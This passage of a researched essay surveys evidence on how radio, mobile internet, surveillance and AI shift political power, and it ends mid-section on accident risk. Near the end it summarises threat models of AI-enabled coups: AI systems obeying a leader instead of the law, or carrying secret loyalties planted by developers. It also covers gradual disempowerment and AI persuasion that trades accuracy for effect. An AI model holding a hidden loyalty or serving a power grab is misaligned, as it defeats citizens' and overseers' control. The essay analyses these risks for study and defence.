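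Either effect is hard to measure because governments put transmitters where many people live and cameras where they expect trouble. A city with many cameras may have more protests than a city with few, even if the cameras deter some protesters. The best studies therefore rely on natural experiments created by hills, borders or a sudden change of government.

### German radio before and after 1933

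German radio carried almost no politics until 1929, when it began broadcasting news that favoured the Weimar Republic's governments and gave the Nazis almost no airtime. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, and over the next five weeks Nazi officials spoke on the radio 28 times, compared with four times in all the years from 1923 until then.

Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, used these changes to estimate how radio affected elections. They calculated the strength of the radio signal in more than 900 districts and compared how the Nazi vote changed in places with good and poor reception. In simplified form, their model is:

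Nazi voteᵢₜ = β(Slantₜ × Exposureᵢₜ) + districtᵢ + electionₜ + controlsᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

Here *i* is a district and *t* an election. *Slant* is 0 in 1928, −1 from 1929 to 1932 and 1 in 1933, so a positive β means that radio moved votes in the direction its programmes leaned at the time. The district term controls for anything about a district that stayed the same between elections.

Radio reduced the Nazi vote while the party's opponents controlled broadcasting, but increased it after the Nazis took over. Adena and colleagues estimate that without radio the Nazis would have won 22.3 per cent of the vote in September 1930 instead of 18.2 per cent, and 41.0 per cent in March 1933 instead of 43.9. The 2.9-point difference in 1933 is about a quarter of what the party had gained since the previous November. Hitler was already chancellor when he first spoke on the radio, so it helped him consolidate power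 rather than gain it.

Adena and colleagues inferred from signal strength and votes that the broadcasts changed listeners' minds. Subscription records confirm that more households had radios where the signal was stronger. Most of Germany is too flat for hills to block a signal, so reception depended heavily on distance from transmitters, which stood near big cities. The researchers allowed for population, distance to a city and earlier voting, and found that reception made no difference to the Nazi vote in 1928, before the programmes became political. The estimate for 1933 is less secure because by then the Nazis also controlled the police and were arresting Communist leaders. If they intimidated voters more in places with good reception, some of the 2.9 points came from intimidation.

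Elections after 1933 no longer measured support, so for the later 1930s the researchers counted antisemitic letters to the newspaper *Der Stürmer* and deportations of Jews before 1942, most of which followed denunciations by ordinary Germans. Radio increased both, especially in towns where people had attacked Jews during the Black Death of 1348 to 1350. In towns with a Jewish community but no such history, radio reduced both. This suggests that the broadcasts changed opinions. If they had only told antisemites that they could act without punishment, they would have had no effect in the more tolerant towns.

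Hitler used a centralised radio system that he had inherited. In the second half of 1932, his predecessors had put the regional broadcasting companies under the Interior Ministry and ordered every station to carry a daily "Government Hour". Centralised control helped the Weimar governments against the Nazis, but it passed to the Nazis when they took over the government.

### Radio in the Rwandan genocide

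Between April and July 1994, Hutu extremists who had seized Rwanda's government led the killing of at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority. The radio station RTLM, founded by members of the same movement, called Tutsis cockroaches and made clear that nobody would punish those who killed them.

Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, estimated how many people took part because of the station. He compared villages within the same commune, a local administrative area, and adjusted for their altitude and distance from the transmitter. The remaining differences in reception depended mostly on whether hills blocked the signal. He measured participation by the number of people local courts later prosecuted, about 77,000 for organised violence, mainly by militias, and 432,000 for violence by individuals.

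When the share of a village with reception rose by one standard deviation, a typical difference between villages, participation was 12 to 13 per cent higher. A station that did not call for genocide had no such effect. Yanagizawa-Drott calculates that RTLM caused about 51,000 of the prosecutions:

51,000 ÷ (77,000 + 432,000) ≈ 10 per cent

About 22,000 of these people took part in militia violence, 16,000 of them because neighbouring villages had reception. Militia members who heard the broadcasts may have recruited others nearby, but he did not observe any recruiting. He also had no data on who listened, so he estimated the link between predicted reception and prosecutions and inferred the listening and persuasion in between.

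Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, argues that reception is a poor measure of who listened. About 34 per cent of households owned a radio, but the signal reached only about 20 per cent of the population. Farmers may have carried radios up to hillside fields where the signal was better, and one militia member spent his mornings listening on the roof of his shop, then told his neighbours what he had heard. However, if people in villages without reception heard the broadcasts anyway, comparing villages with and without reception would tend to understate RTLM's influence. The criticism is more serious if errors in predicted reception vary with terrain in a way also linked to violence. Danning notes that many families had settled in valley bottoms, which might create such a link, but does not show that it did.

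Danning also points out that the sociologist Nyseth Brehm analysed the same data by commune and found no significant link between reception and the level of killing. But comparing whole communes loses the differences in reception that hills create between nearby villages. Reception was also better in the north, where fewer Tutsis lived and the rebel army that ended the genocide arrived first, which could hide an effect of radio.

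Finally, Danning removed radio reception from Yanagizawa-Drott's model to see whether its predictions got worse. They barely changed, he explains in *Research casts more doubt on the assumption that ‘hate speech’ causes violence*, a summary on the website of FIRE, the free-speech organisation where he worked. But a factor that causes a tenth of the violence could add little to the predictions if other causes explain most of the differences between villages.

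Interviews give a better idea of how much radio mattered. The political scientist Scott Straus interviewed 210 convicted perpetrators and found that local people had mobilised most of them. He also noted that RTLM's most extreme broadcasts came after most of the killing. These findings are compatible with RTLM accounting for about 10 per cent of participation. The natural experiment is good evidence that RTLM increased the violence, but the exact share is uncertain.

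### Mobile internet and censorship

Radio has few senders and many listeners, while anyone with a smartphone can publish a video. Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya (2019), in *3G Internet and Confidence in Government*, examined whether this difference weakens governments. They used surveys of 840,537 people in 116 countries between 2008 and 2017, when 3G networks first let people browse the web freely on their phones, and compared opinions in the same region before and after 3G arrived. As a check, they also used the frequency of lightning, which damages equipment and so delays network construction for reasons unrelated to politics.

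In an average region, 39 per cent of the population gained access to mobile broadband over the decade. This reduced confidence in the national government by 2.5 percentage points, from an average of 51 per cent, and raised the share of people who thought the government was corrupt by 1.4 points, from 77 per cent. According to FREE Policy Briefs' *Political Implications of the Rise of Mobile Broadband Internet* (2021), a rise of 2.2 percentage points in unemployment has the same effect on approval.

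Where governments censored the internet, 3G had no effect on approval of the government, although more people went online there too. Approval fell most where the internet was free but the government controlled newspapers and television, so people could get news on their phones that they could not get elsewhere. In the least corrupt countries, such as Denmark and Switzerland, approval rose.

Guriev and colleagues tested whether people lost confidence because they learned of real corruption. Actual corruption scandals, including those in the leaked financial records known as the Panama Papers, increased perceptions of corruption more in regions with 3G. Some of the lost confidence therefore came from accurate information. False stories may also have contributed, but the researchers had no systematic data on them.

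The censorship finding is weaker evidence than the 3G finding, because countries that censor the internet differ from others in many ways. People living under censorship may also be afraid to criticise their government to a pollster, which would make 3G look harmless to the government even if it was not.

In European elections, the arrival of 3G reduced governing parties' vote share by an average of 4.7 percentage points over the decade. Right-wing populists gained 4.6 points and left-wing populists 3.6, while other opposition parties gained nothing. Populists also lost votes when in government. Uncensored mobile internet seems to make it harder for any party to stay in power, which does not necessarily benefit people who want more democracy.

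### Informers in East Germany

Governments keep surveillance secret, so the best evidence on its effects often appears only after a government has fallen. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, relied mainly on human informers who reported on colleagues, neighbours and friends. *The long-term costs of government surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) compares people on either side of East Germany's internal administrative borders. The Stasi's regional offices recruited at different rates, so the number of informers could change sharply at a border even though the people on either side were otherwise similar.

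After German reunification, people in places where there had been more spies trusted each other and public institutions less. They also had lower incomes, more unemployment and less self-employment. The researchers measured the density of spies and these later outcomes, and inferred that the spying caused the difference by teaching people not to confide in one another.

The study shows that surveillance can do lasting damage to citizens, but not whether it protected the East German government. The Stasi could not prevent the state's collapse in 1989, although it may have delayed it by breaking up opposition groups earlier.

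Digital monitoring might not destroy trust in the way informers did, because it doesn't depend on people reporting on their friends. The political scientist Xu Xu compared the two in survey experiments in China. According to a summary of his talk in Rutgers' *China Calendar* (2022), both discouraged people from taking part in politics, but digital surveillance seemed less intrusive and so could expand without much resistance. If he is right, governments can avoid some of the damage the Stasi's methods caused and still deter people from political activity.

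### Digital surveillance and targeted repression in China

A dictator who does not know who his opponents are may have to keep everyone content. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, argues that digital surveillance removes this need. Suppose a city has 100,000 residents, 100 of whom would organise a revolt if living conditions got worse. A government that can't identify them might spend $50 a person on public services to prevent a revolt, or $5 million in total. If it can identify all 100 for $2 million and arrest them for $10,000 each, it can spend $3 million instead, and the other residents lose the services.

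Xu tested the theory by comparing Chinese counties before and after they installed digital surveillance systems. To account for national trends, he also compared them with counties that installed the systems at other times. After installation, counties spent more on public security, arrested more political activists and provided fewer public goods. Xu could not observe whether officials used the systems to choose whom to arrest, or whether they cut public goods because they had less to fear from the public. Counties may also have installed the systems when they were already planning a crackdown.

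The example assumes that surveillance is perfectly accurate. If software found all 100 organisers but also wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the other residents, the police would have about 1,100 suspects, ten out of eleven of them innocent. Arresting them all would cost $11 million, more than the public services would, and might create new opponents. Targeted repression therefore depends on accurate technology or on police who investigate further.

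Unrest can lead officials to buy cameras, which makes it hard to measure how surveillance affects unrest. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman, 2023), a study of government contracts for facial recognition in China, found that local governments bought more of the technology after unrest. To test whether it worked, the study used the weather, which makes protests more or less likely for reasons unrelated to policing. Weather that usually brought people onto the streets led to less unrest in places that had already bought more facial recognition.

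The study measured contracts, weather and recorded unrest, not people's motives, so it is an inference that they stayed at home because they feared a camera would identify them. Places that bought more facial recognition may also have improved their policing in other ways, and a government that censors news of protests could reduce recorded unrest without preventing any. Still, the use of weather data makes the study better evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison, and it is the closest available test of whether AI helps a government control protest.

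*Xi Jinping's Surveillance State*, by Deng, Demes and Chen, describes how the Chinese authorities combine cameras and other digital technology with grassroots organisations. A study of facial recognition alone may therefore overstate the software's effect, because people did some of the work.

The effect may also weaken with time. In *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, Chen and Zhan argue that constant monitoring makes people regulate their own behaviour and watch one another, but that they gradually get used to it and reassess the risk of disobeying. *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?* (Chen and Zhan, 2025) used survey experiments with more than 2,000 people in China to examine whether people accept four kinds of digital control, including cameras in public places. It treats acceptance as a balance of risks and benefits that depends on how intrusive a measure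 is and whether people realise that the state intends to control them. For example, people may support cameras as protection against thieves but withdraw that support once they see that the cameras protect the government.

### Exports of surveillance technology

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), by the same economists as *AI-tocracy*, found that autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy surveillance AI from China, and more so in years of domestic unrest. Imports from the United States did not follow this pattern. The purchases coincided with a decline in the quality of the buyers' political institutions, but they may not have caused it, since a government that fears unrest might buy surveillance AI and weaken the courts at the same time.

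Companies in democracies also supply such governments. In *Shadows of Control* (2025), Amnesty International traced Pakistan's phone-monitoring system and national firewall to suppliers in China, Europe, North America and the United Arab Emirates. An export ban by one country would therefore have limited effect if the others kept selling. The report is good evidence of who supplied the equipment, but not of how many people stayed silent because of it.

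### Persuasion by AI

Unlike a radio broadcast, a chatbot can answer each person's objections. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 participants. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27 per cent more persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual made less difference. The most effective methods worked by filling the conversation with factual claims, but they also made those claims less accurate.

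Lin and colleagues reported similar results in *Persuading voters using human–AI dialogues* (2025). Before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, they randomly assigned people to talk to a model that argued for one of the leading candidates. The conversations shifted preferences more than political video advertisements usually do.

Random assignment makes these studies stronger evidence of persuasion than the historical work on radio, but the researchers measured only opinions, after a conversation that participants had agreed to have. Adena and colleagues measured votes in a real election, after a campaign in which listeners could turn off the radio and rivals could still hold some meetings. Nobody has yet measured whether a government can use chatbots to increase its support across a whole country.

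A government could control what chatbots say by regulating the companies that run them. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values", so private companies have to shape their models' answers to suit the state. Someone who asks a chatbot about a corruption scandal may get a refusal or an official version, and may not realise that anything is missing. This could extend censorship from web pages to conversations with chatbots. Open-weight models are harder to control because users can change how they respond, although few people have the hardware or skill to change the largest ones.

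AI could also reduce the labour needed to read what people write. Each of Britain's cable censors in the First World War handled about 280 messages a day. A language model can sort far more, in many languages, and pick out criticism that contains no forbidden words. The errors in the example of the 100 organisers would then matter more, because software that reads everyone's messages would wrongly flag a huge number of people as suspects, even with a low error rate.

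### Did the opposition's advantage last?

Opposition movements have often benefited from the same technologies. Danning cites research on BBC broadcasts to Italy late in the Second World War, which found more resistance activity in places with better reception. The research relied on sunspots, which disrupt radio signals, to study the broadcasts' effect. But another study he cites found no link between West German television and protests in East Germany. Guriev and colleagues cite evidence that high-speed internet helped end the 40-year rule of Malaysia's governing coalition, and that an earlier generation of mobile phones made protests more likely during economic downturns in Africa.

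Diendan's *How Technology Strengthens Autocracy* recounts how social media helped protesters remove long-standing dictators in Egypt, Libya, Tunisia and Yemen in the early 2010s. Many people began to call the internet a "liberation technology". These four cases are weak support for that name, because they are famous because the dictators fell, and social media was not the only cause. In Libya, for example, NATO's bombing helped defeat Gaddafi.

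Governments learned from the uprisings to use more selective methods. When the Egyptian government shut down almost all internet access in January 2011, it disrupted businesses and showed the whole country that it was afraid, and President Mubarak still lost power two weeks later. Feldstein's *How Dictators’ Digital Dilemma Constrains Leaders’ Choices* describes how autocrats now combine targeted surveillance, blocking and disinformation to prevent mass demonstrations. Some may even have welcomed the internet for this purpose. *How Authoritarianism Transforms* cites work by Rød and Weidmann (2015) on how autocracies use the internet as a "repression technology".

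The best evidence on whether the opposition's advantage lasted comes from the 3G study. The effect of coverage on government approval stayed about the same from 2008 to 2017, so people did not get used to bad news about their governments. But the effect was absent in countries that censored the internet, so the advantage seems to have lasted where governments left the network open and disappeared, or never existed, where they did not. The survey measured opinions, however, and people who lose confidence in a government do not necessarily protest against it.

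A government that can identify its opponents still needs police willing to arrest them and soldiers willing to confront crowds. On 9 October 1989, the East German authorities had informers throughout the opposition and thousands of armed men in Leipzig, but the security forces let about 70,000 people march through the city that evening.

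## Do people lose political power when rulers and employers need them less?

The security forces in Leipzig had a hold over the East German government because it needed them to obey. Workers and taxpayers can have a similar hold over a government, and workers over an employer. This is leverage, the influence people have because rulers or employers need their labour, taxes or military service. Several recent works on AI argue that most people could lose it. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

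1. People hold political power partly because rulers and employers need their labour, taxes or military service.
2. Some technologies reduce that need.
3. Institutions such as elections, courts and property rights do not fully make up for the loss.
4. Therefore, when such a technology spreads, power concentrates among those who control it.

The word "partly" makes the first premise hard to disprove, because any right that people keep after losing leverage could have another basis. A more useful test is whether people gained rights or income when rulers needed them more and lost them when rulers needed them less.

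### Cheap and expensive weapons

George Orwell argued in *You and the Atom Bomb*, a newspaper essay of October 1945, that expensive weapons favour despotism and cheap, simple ones give ordinary people a chance. He classed tanks, battleships and bombers as tyrannical, and longbows, muskets, rifles and hand grenades as democratic. He credited the success of the American and French revolutions to the musket, which almost any country could make. Only three or four countries had the industry to make an atomic bomb. He therefore expected two or three super-states to divide the world between them, avoid using the bomb on each other, and rule over people who had lost all power to revolt.

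Nuclear states have so far avoided using the bomb on each other, as Orwell predicted, but much of the rest of his prediction did not happen. Dozens of colonies became independent over the next three decades, some of them after guerrilla wars. Three of the first four countries to build the bomb were democracies and remained so. A government can't easily use a nuclear weapon against a crowd in its own capital, so the bomb gave rulers little new power over their citizens. Orwell supported his rule with famous examples instead of a count of cases, and he accepted that it had exceptions. English kings, for instance, relied on longbowmen for generations without giving most of them a vote.

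Orwell's rule is mainly about people's ability to fight their government, which is different from the leverage they have when the government needs them. A conscript has that leverage even if the government owns his rifle, while a farmer with a rifle can resist an army that has no use for him.

### Railways and mass armies

Before railways, an army had to live largely off the land it marched through. Napoleon's armies moved quickly partly because they would have starved if they stayed in one place. Trains could bring food, ammunition and reinforcements from hundreds of miles away, and the telegraph let generals direct forces too large for one person to see.

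To measure the effect, *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) compiles data on thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. The averages below are for years when these countries were at war.

| Century | Average size of armed forces | Share of population |
|---|---|---|
| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8% |
| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6% |
| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7% |
| 20th | 2,763,000 | 3.4% |

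They then tested whether mobilisation changed after three dates:

Mobilisationᵢₜ = countryᵢ + β₁(after 1789) + β₂(after 1859) + β₃(after 1970) + εᵢₜ

Some scholars credit the French Revolution, which began in 1789, with inventing the idea of a whole nation in arms. France made the first major military use of railways in its 1859 campaign in Italy. By about 1970, cruise missiles could deliver explosives accurately from a distance. The country term allows for lasting differences between countries.

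The French Revolution made no significant difference across the thirteen powers. After 1859, armed forces were about two million larger on average, and the share of the population serving was 2.1 percentage points higher. After 1970 that share fell back to roughly its level before 1859.

The two world wars account for much of the increase, since the share serving in the nineteenth century was no higher than before. The dates alone could reflect something other than railways. But Onorato and colleagues also found that countries with more railway track mobilised more people, and countries with cruise missiles mobilised fewer. Once their model included track and missiles, the dates 1859 and 1970 no longer had a significant effect. They considered whether governments had built more railways because they wanted large armies. Earlier research suggests not, because governments that expected a war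 tended to nationalise railways but seldom built more track. Onorato and colleagues had no similar evidence for missiles, and the great powers fought few wars after 1970, so the explanation for the decline of mass armies is less secure than the one for their rise.

Railways changed who had to serve in armies. A seventeenth-century state short of soldiers could hire foreigners, who made up about half of the Dutch army and more than four fifths of the Swedish forces in several battles of the Thirty Years War. Paying market wages to the millions of men in railway-era armies would have required ruinous taxes, so governments conscripted them. Most early conscription systems let the rich buy their way out. Austria ended this practice in 1868, Russia in 1874 and France in 1905, and the middle classes then served alongside peasants and labourers.

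Railways are expensive and a few people control them, but they made governments need ordinary people more. This contradicts Orwell's rule that expensive weapons favour despotism. The number of people needed to use a weapon seems to matter at least as much for ordinary people's leverage as its cost.

The link between mass armies and political rights is weaker. Several countries extended the vote around the First World War, including Britain in 1918. But France had given all men the vote in 1848, before armies made much use of railways, and the Soviet Union and Nazi Germany were dictatorships when they raised two of the largest armies in history.

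### Did mass armies lead to higher taxes on the rich?

Taxes provide a more precise test than voting rights because rates are easy to compare. Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Democracy, War, and Wealth*, examined two centuries of inheritance taxes to see whether heavy taxation of the rich followed the spread of the vote or mass mobilisation for war. They compared changes in countries that experienced one of these events with changes over the same period in countries that did not. Suppose a country that mobilised raised its top rate from 10 to 40 per cent while a country that stayed out of the war raised its rate from 10 to 20. The estimated effect of mobilisation would be:

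(40 − 10) − (20 − 10) = 20 percentage points

They found very strong evidence that mobilisation raised inheritance taxes and little evidence that voting rights did. Juliana Londoño Vélez reached a similar conclusion about income tax, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Does war drive progressive income taxation?* (2015). She counted wars in which more than 2 per cent of the population served.

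These results fit the idea that conscripts had leverage, but Scheve and Stasavage explain them mainly by fairness. In *The Conscription of Wealth* (2010), they argue that mass warfare led people to demand higher taxes on the wealthy, on the grounds that a state that conscripted poor men's labour should also conscript rich men's money. This argument can persuade voters even if no soldier threatens to stop fighting. Mass wars are also very expensive, so some governments may have taxed the rich because they had run out of other sources of money.

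Ordinary people did not always gain when rulers needed them. In *War, inequality, and taxation*, Dorr and Shin (2020) studied up to 18 countries and argue that mass warfare raised taxes on the rich only where elites lacked the economic resources to prevent it.

Taxes on the rich fell again as memories of the world wars faded, according to EuropeNow's review of Scheve and Stasavage's *Taxing the Rich*. Modern weapons also let governments fight with fewer soldiers, which weakens the shared-sacrifice argument for taxing the rich. But nobody lost the vote when Britain ended conscription in 1960 or when the United States did so in 1973. People kept their political rights after their military leverage declined, though they may have lost some of the redistribution that came with it. They lost only part of their leverage, because governments still needed them as workers and taxpayers.

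### Wages in the Industrial Revolution

Britain's early industrialisation is the usual example of machines weakening workers. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) compared output per worker with the real wage, meaning what a worker's pay could buy.

| Period | Growth in output per worker | Growth in real wage |
|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | 46% | 12% |
| 1840–1900 | 90% | 123% |

Allen named the first period after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English workers in the 1840s. Allen attributes the pause in wage growth to a shortage of capital. Inventions increased the demand for machinery and buildings, which raised profits. Capital's share of national income rose from about 20 per cent in the late eighteenth century to more than 40 per cent by the mid-nineteenth. Owners saved and invested much of this income, and once there was enough capital to make full use of the inventions, wages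 rose with productivity.

Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, disputes the size of the gap. He recalculates the growth in output per worker between 1780 and 1840 as 39 per cent using Allen's own method, and newer data give almost the same figure. He also argues that Allen used the wrong prices to work out labour's share of national income. The correct formula is:

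labour's share = (money wage ÷ price of output) ÷ output per worker

Allen lacked good data on the price of output, so he adjusted wages by the cost of living instead. The two measures diverged because British factories made cloth, which was getting cheaper, while workers spent much of their pay on food. If a weaver's wage and the price of bread stay the same while the price of cloth halves, the weaver can buy no more bread and their standard of living barely changes, but the mill owner must sell twice as much cloth to pay the wage.

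Crafts includes the price of output in the formula and finds that labour's share rose from 55.8 per cent in 1800 to 60.2 per cent in 1860, whereas Allen estimated 44.4 per cent for 1860. Crafts agrees that profits took a growing share, but mostly at the expense of landowners. He concludes that the period is not a precedent for AI sharply reducing labour's share.

Crafts measures labour's share better because he values wages and output at the same prices, but workers' purchasing power grew slowly even so. Allen (2021), in *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market*, still describes the average real wage as flat between 1770 and 1840, and sees a similar pattern after 1970.

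Neither economist measured political power. Most British workers had no vote when the slow growth in wages began, and Parliament made breaking textile machines a capital offence in 1812. Many working men gained the vote in 1867 and 1884, when wages were rising quickly. This timing fits the first premise, but wages and voting rights could both have had other causes. Mill owners also never stopped needing labour. Machines ruined many skilled weavers but created jobs for other people, including children, so the period shows what happens when employers need different workers rather than hardly any.

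### The cotton gin

The cotton gin made American planters need enslaved workers more, and those workers gained no power from it. Cotton grown inland in the South had sticky seeds, and a person needed about a day to remove them from a pound of cotton by hand. Eli Whitney's gin, invented in 1793, could clean about 50 pounds a day. After that, the harvest was limited mainly by how much cotton people could plant and pick, and no machine could yet do this work.

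The census counted about 700,000 enslaved people in the United States in 1790 and nearly four million in 1860. Demand from British mills and the seizure of new land helped drive the growth of cotton farming, but the mills could not have used much inland cotton without the cotton gin, which cleaned it quickly. The price of enslaved workers rose, and the money went to the people who sold them. Over the same period, many Southern states made it a crime to teach enslaved people to read and made it harder for owners to free them.

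People have leverage only if they can withhold what others need from them. A mill worker who went on strike risked losing wages or a job, but an enslaved worker who refused to pick cotton risked being whipped or sold away from their family, and courts and armed patrols supported the owner. As the work became more valuable, owners had more to gain from preventing refusal.

During the Civil War, around 180,000 Black men, many of whom had escaped from slavery, served in the Union army. The Union needed soldiers and could not force people to leave the Confederacy and enlist, so people who had been enslaved gained influence once they could choose whom to help. Black soldiers' service strengthened the case for citizenship and for the constitutional amendment of 1870, which prohibited states from denying men the vote because of their race.

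### Oil and democracy

A government that earns its money from oil can collect less tax, so it has less reason to listen to taxpayers. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested the claim that oil weakens democracy with data on 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He found that oil and mineral wealth tended to make states less democratic, and at least limited support for three mechanisms:

- **Rentier effect:** the government keeps taxes low and spends money on patronage, which reduces demands for accountability.
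- **Repression effect:** oil money pays for more police and soldiers.
- **Modernisation effect:** growth based on oil does not bring the social and cultural changes that tend to lead to democracy.

Only the low taxes in the first mechanism involve people losing leverage over their rulers. Ross cites the political scientist Jill Crystal, who found that after the discovery of oil, the rulers of Kuwait and Qatar became less accountable to the merchants they had once relied on. But he also cites John Waterbury, who saw little evidence that taxation in the Middle East had ever led people to demand representation. Heavy taxes had caused revolts, but not pressure for democracy.

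In 2011 the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged the idea that oil wealth hinders democracy. A badly governed country may depend on oil because its other industries have failed, so comparing it with a well-governed country can wrongly suggest that oil caused the bad government. Haber and Menaldo instead followed individual countries over time, using data from 1800 to 2006, and found no general tendency for oil or other resources to prevent democracy.

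Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and argued that both sides were partly right. Before the 1970s, foreign companies kept most of the profits from poorer countries' oil, and oil made no clear difference to whether dictatorships became democracies. Governments then nationalised the companies' assets or negotiated better terms. Between 1940 and 1980, dictatorships with and without significant oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without significant oil did so at more than twice the rate of those producing at least $100 worth per person each year. With a threshold of $500, the rate was five times as high.

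They also found that one of Haber and Menaldo's tests lacked a comparison group of countries without oil. Most of the 53 resource-rich countries in the test had become more democratic over time, which seemed to show that resources did not hinder democracy. But countries without oil had become democratic faster.

The change after the 1970s is good evidence for the argument about leverage, because the resource stayed the same and only the recipient of the money changed. However, governments that received the money could use it to fund police as well as to cut taxes, so the timing does not show which mechanism was at work. Waldner and Smith's *Survivorship Bias in Comparative Politics* adds that if oil helps some small monarchies survive as independent states, a dataset of existing states will contain too many oil-rich monarchies. Their *Rethinking the Resource Curse* (2021) describes large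 differences between regions and substantial evidence against any political effect. Brooks and Kurtz's *Oil "Rents" and Political Development* suggests that scholars may agree less than they did a decade or more earlier.

Andersen and Ross's finding, if correct, concerns dictatorships that failed to become democracies, not democracies that collapsed. Norway's fuel exports were worth about 13 per cent of its GDP in 1995, and it remained a democracy. Some researchers cited by Brooks and Kurtz think oil stabilises whatever government a country already has.

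### Three arguments about AI

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar apply the argument to soldiers and officials. Anyone who wants to seize power illegally has always needed help from many people, any of whom might refuse or warn others. AI systems that could do the work of soldiers, officials and weapons designers would remove this obstacle. The paper describes three dangers. A head of state could deploy systems that obey him instead of the law. Developers could give a system a secret loyalty that remains after a government or army adopts it. Or a small group could have sole access to systems much better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion or cyberattacks, for instance because AI had sped up the group's research.

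Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose power without a coup, through steps that may each be sensible for the person who takes them. Economies, governments and culture serve people fairly well partly because they need people to function. A company that replaces its staff with cheaper AI can undercut companies that don't, so even managers who dislike the trend have to follow it. As wages fall, governments collect more of their revenue from AI companies, give more weight to what those companies want, and pass laws that favour replacing more workers.

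Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare AI to oil in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). Governments pay for schools, roads and hospitals partly because healthy, educated people produce more and pay more tax. If governments and companies earned most of their income from AI, they would have less reason to spend on people.

The comparison with oil is reasonable for government revenue, but the effect depends on who receives the money. Suppose a government collects $60 of every $100 of revenue from taxes on workers. A general strike would quickly damage its budget. If ten AI companies paid the $60 instead, the government could ignore a strike but not the companies, whose owners would gain the leverage that workers lost. If the government owned the AI systems, it would depend on neither workers nor companies for that money. Andersen and Ross's work on oil suggests that government ownership is more dangerous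 for citizens than company ownership, though foreign oil companies had less reason to take part in a country's politics than domestic AI companies would.

None of the historical technologies replaced most workers and most enforcers at the same time, so people who lost one kind of leverage could keep another. Railways increased the need for soldiers. When armies shrank after 1970, factories and offices still needed staff. British mills that replaced their old workers needed new ones. Oil made some rulers less dependent on taxpayers, but those rulers still needed people willing to serve as police and soldiers.

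The three arguments depend on this unprecedented step to different degrees. The coup argument requires AI to replace soldiers and officials, but a coup could happen while most other people still had jobs. Drago and Laine's argument requires AI to replace most workers, though the police could still be human. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose several kinds of influence together, so they have the least historical evidence to draw on.

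### How many workers has AI replaced?

By 2026, AI had come nowhere near replacing most workers. The clearest early job losses were among young people. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used American payroll records to compare the jobs in which AI can do the most work, such as programming and customer service, with jobs in which it can do less. After late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the first group fell by 13 per cent relative to the second. Older workers in the same jobs saw no such fall. The losses were greatest where people used AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them with the tasks.

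The comparison accounted for events that affected a whole company, such as a fall in sales. It is harder to rule out other changes that affected young programmers in particular, such as the end of the pandemic hiring boom at technology companies.

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found a much smaller effect in Denmark. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), they linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of pay and hours. They ruled out average effects on pay or hours larger than 1 per cent two years after the release of ChatGPT. Many of these workers used chatbots, but most saved only a little time.

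Both studies cover weaker models than those available in 2026, so they do not show the effects of later ones. Employment figures can also miss an early loss of leverage, because workers may accept less pay or fewer rights to keep their jobs if their employer can credibly threaten to replace them with AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little sign of this in pay, which had changed much less than employment.

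### Can law, ownership and elections make up for lost leverage?

Retired people show that political power need not depend on current work. Few have jobs or could serve in an army, and many receive more from the state than they pay in tax. Yet they vote in large numbers, and governments that try to cut pensions often lose support. Pensioners also have allies among workers, who expect to retire themselves. If AI replaced most workers, people without jobs could still outvote everyone else, but they would have fewer allies whose work the government needed.

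Owning shares could give people an income that does not depend on work. Someone with shares in AI companies would benefit as the companies replaced staff. At present this would protect only a minority, because the richest tenth of American households own most of the country's shares. A government could buy shares for everyone, much as Norway invests its oil revenue in a national fund, but the fund would protect people only as long as they could stop the government from spending it on something else.

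Both votes and property depend on enforcement. The Fifteenth Amendment of 1870 remained in the American constitution after federal troops stopped protecting Black voters in the South. Louisiana had about 130,000 registered Black voters in 1896. In 1898 it adopted a new constitution with literacy and property tests designed to exclude them, and by 1904 about 1,300 were registered. Planters needed Black farm workers throughout this period, but neither that need nor the law protected Black people's right to vote once the federal government was unwilling to enforce it.

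Who controls the police and soldiers may therefore matter more than how many people have jobs. They can refuse an order to ignore a court or cancel an election, although they often obey. Davidson and colleagues propose that governments build a similar check into AI. Military and official systems would have to follow the law instead of any one person's orders, and outside experts would inspect them for secret loyalties. That would protect citizens only if inspectors could reliably detect secret loyalties and the head of government could not change the systems after the inspection.

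## Does concentrated control prevent accidents and misuse?

People who worry about concentrated power may want a technology to be widely available, while those who worry about accidents and terrorism may want as few people as possible to have it. Every holder could make a mistake, suffer a theft or decide to do harm. But when only a few organisations hold a technology, each may hold a lot of it, so a single failure can do more damage. Outsiders may also know too little about the technology to notice a problem.

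### How the number of holders affects risk

Suppose *n* organisations hold a dangerous technology, each has a chance *p* of a serious failure in any year, and one failure does not make another more likely. Then:

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

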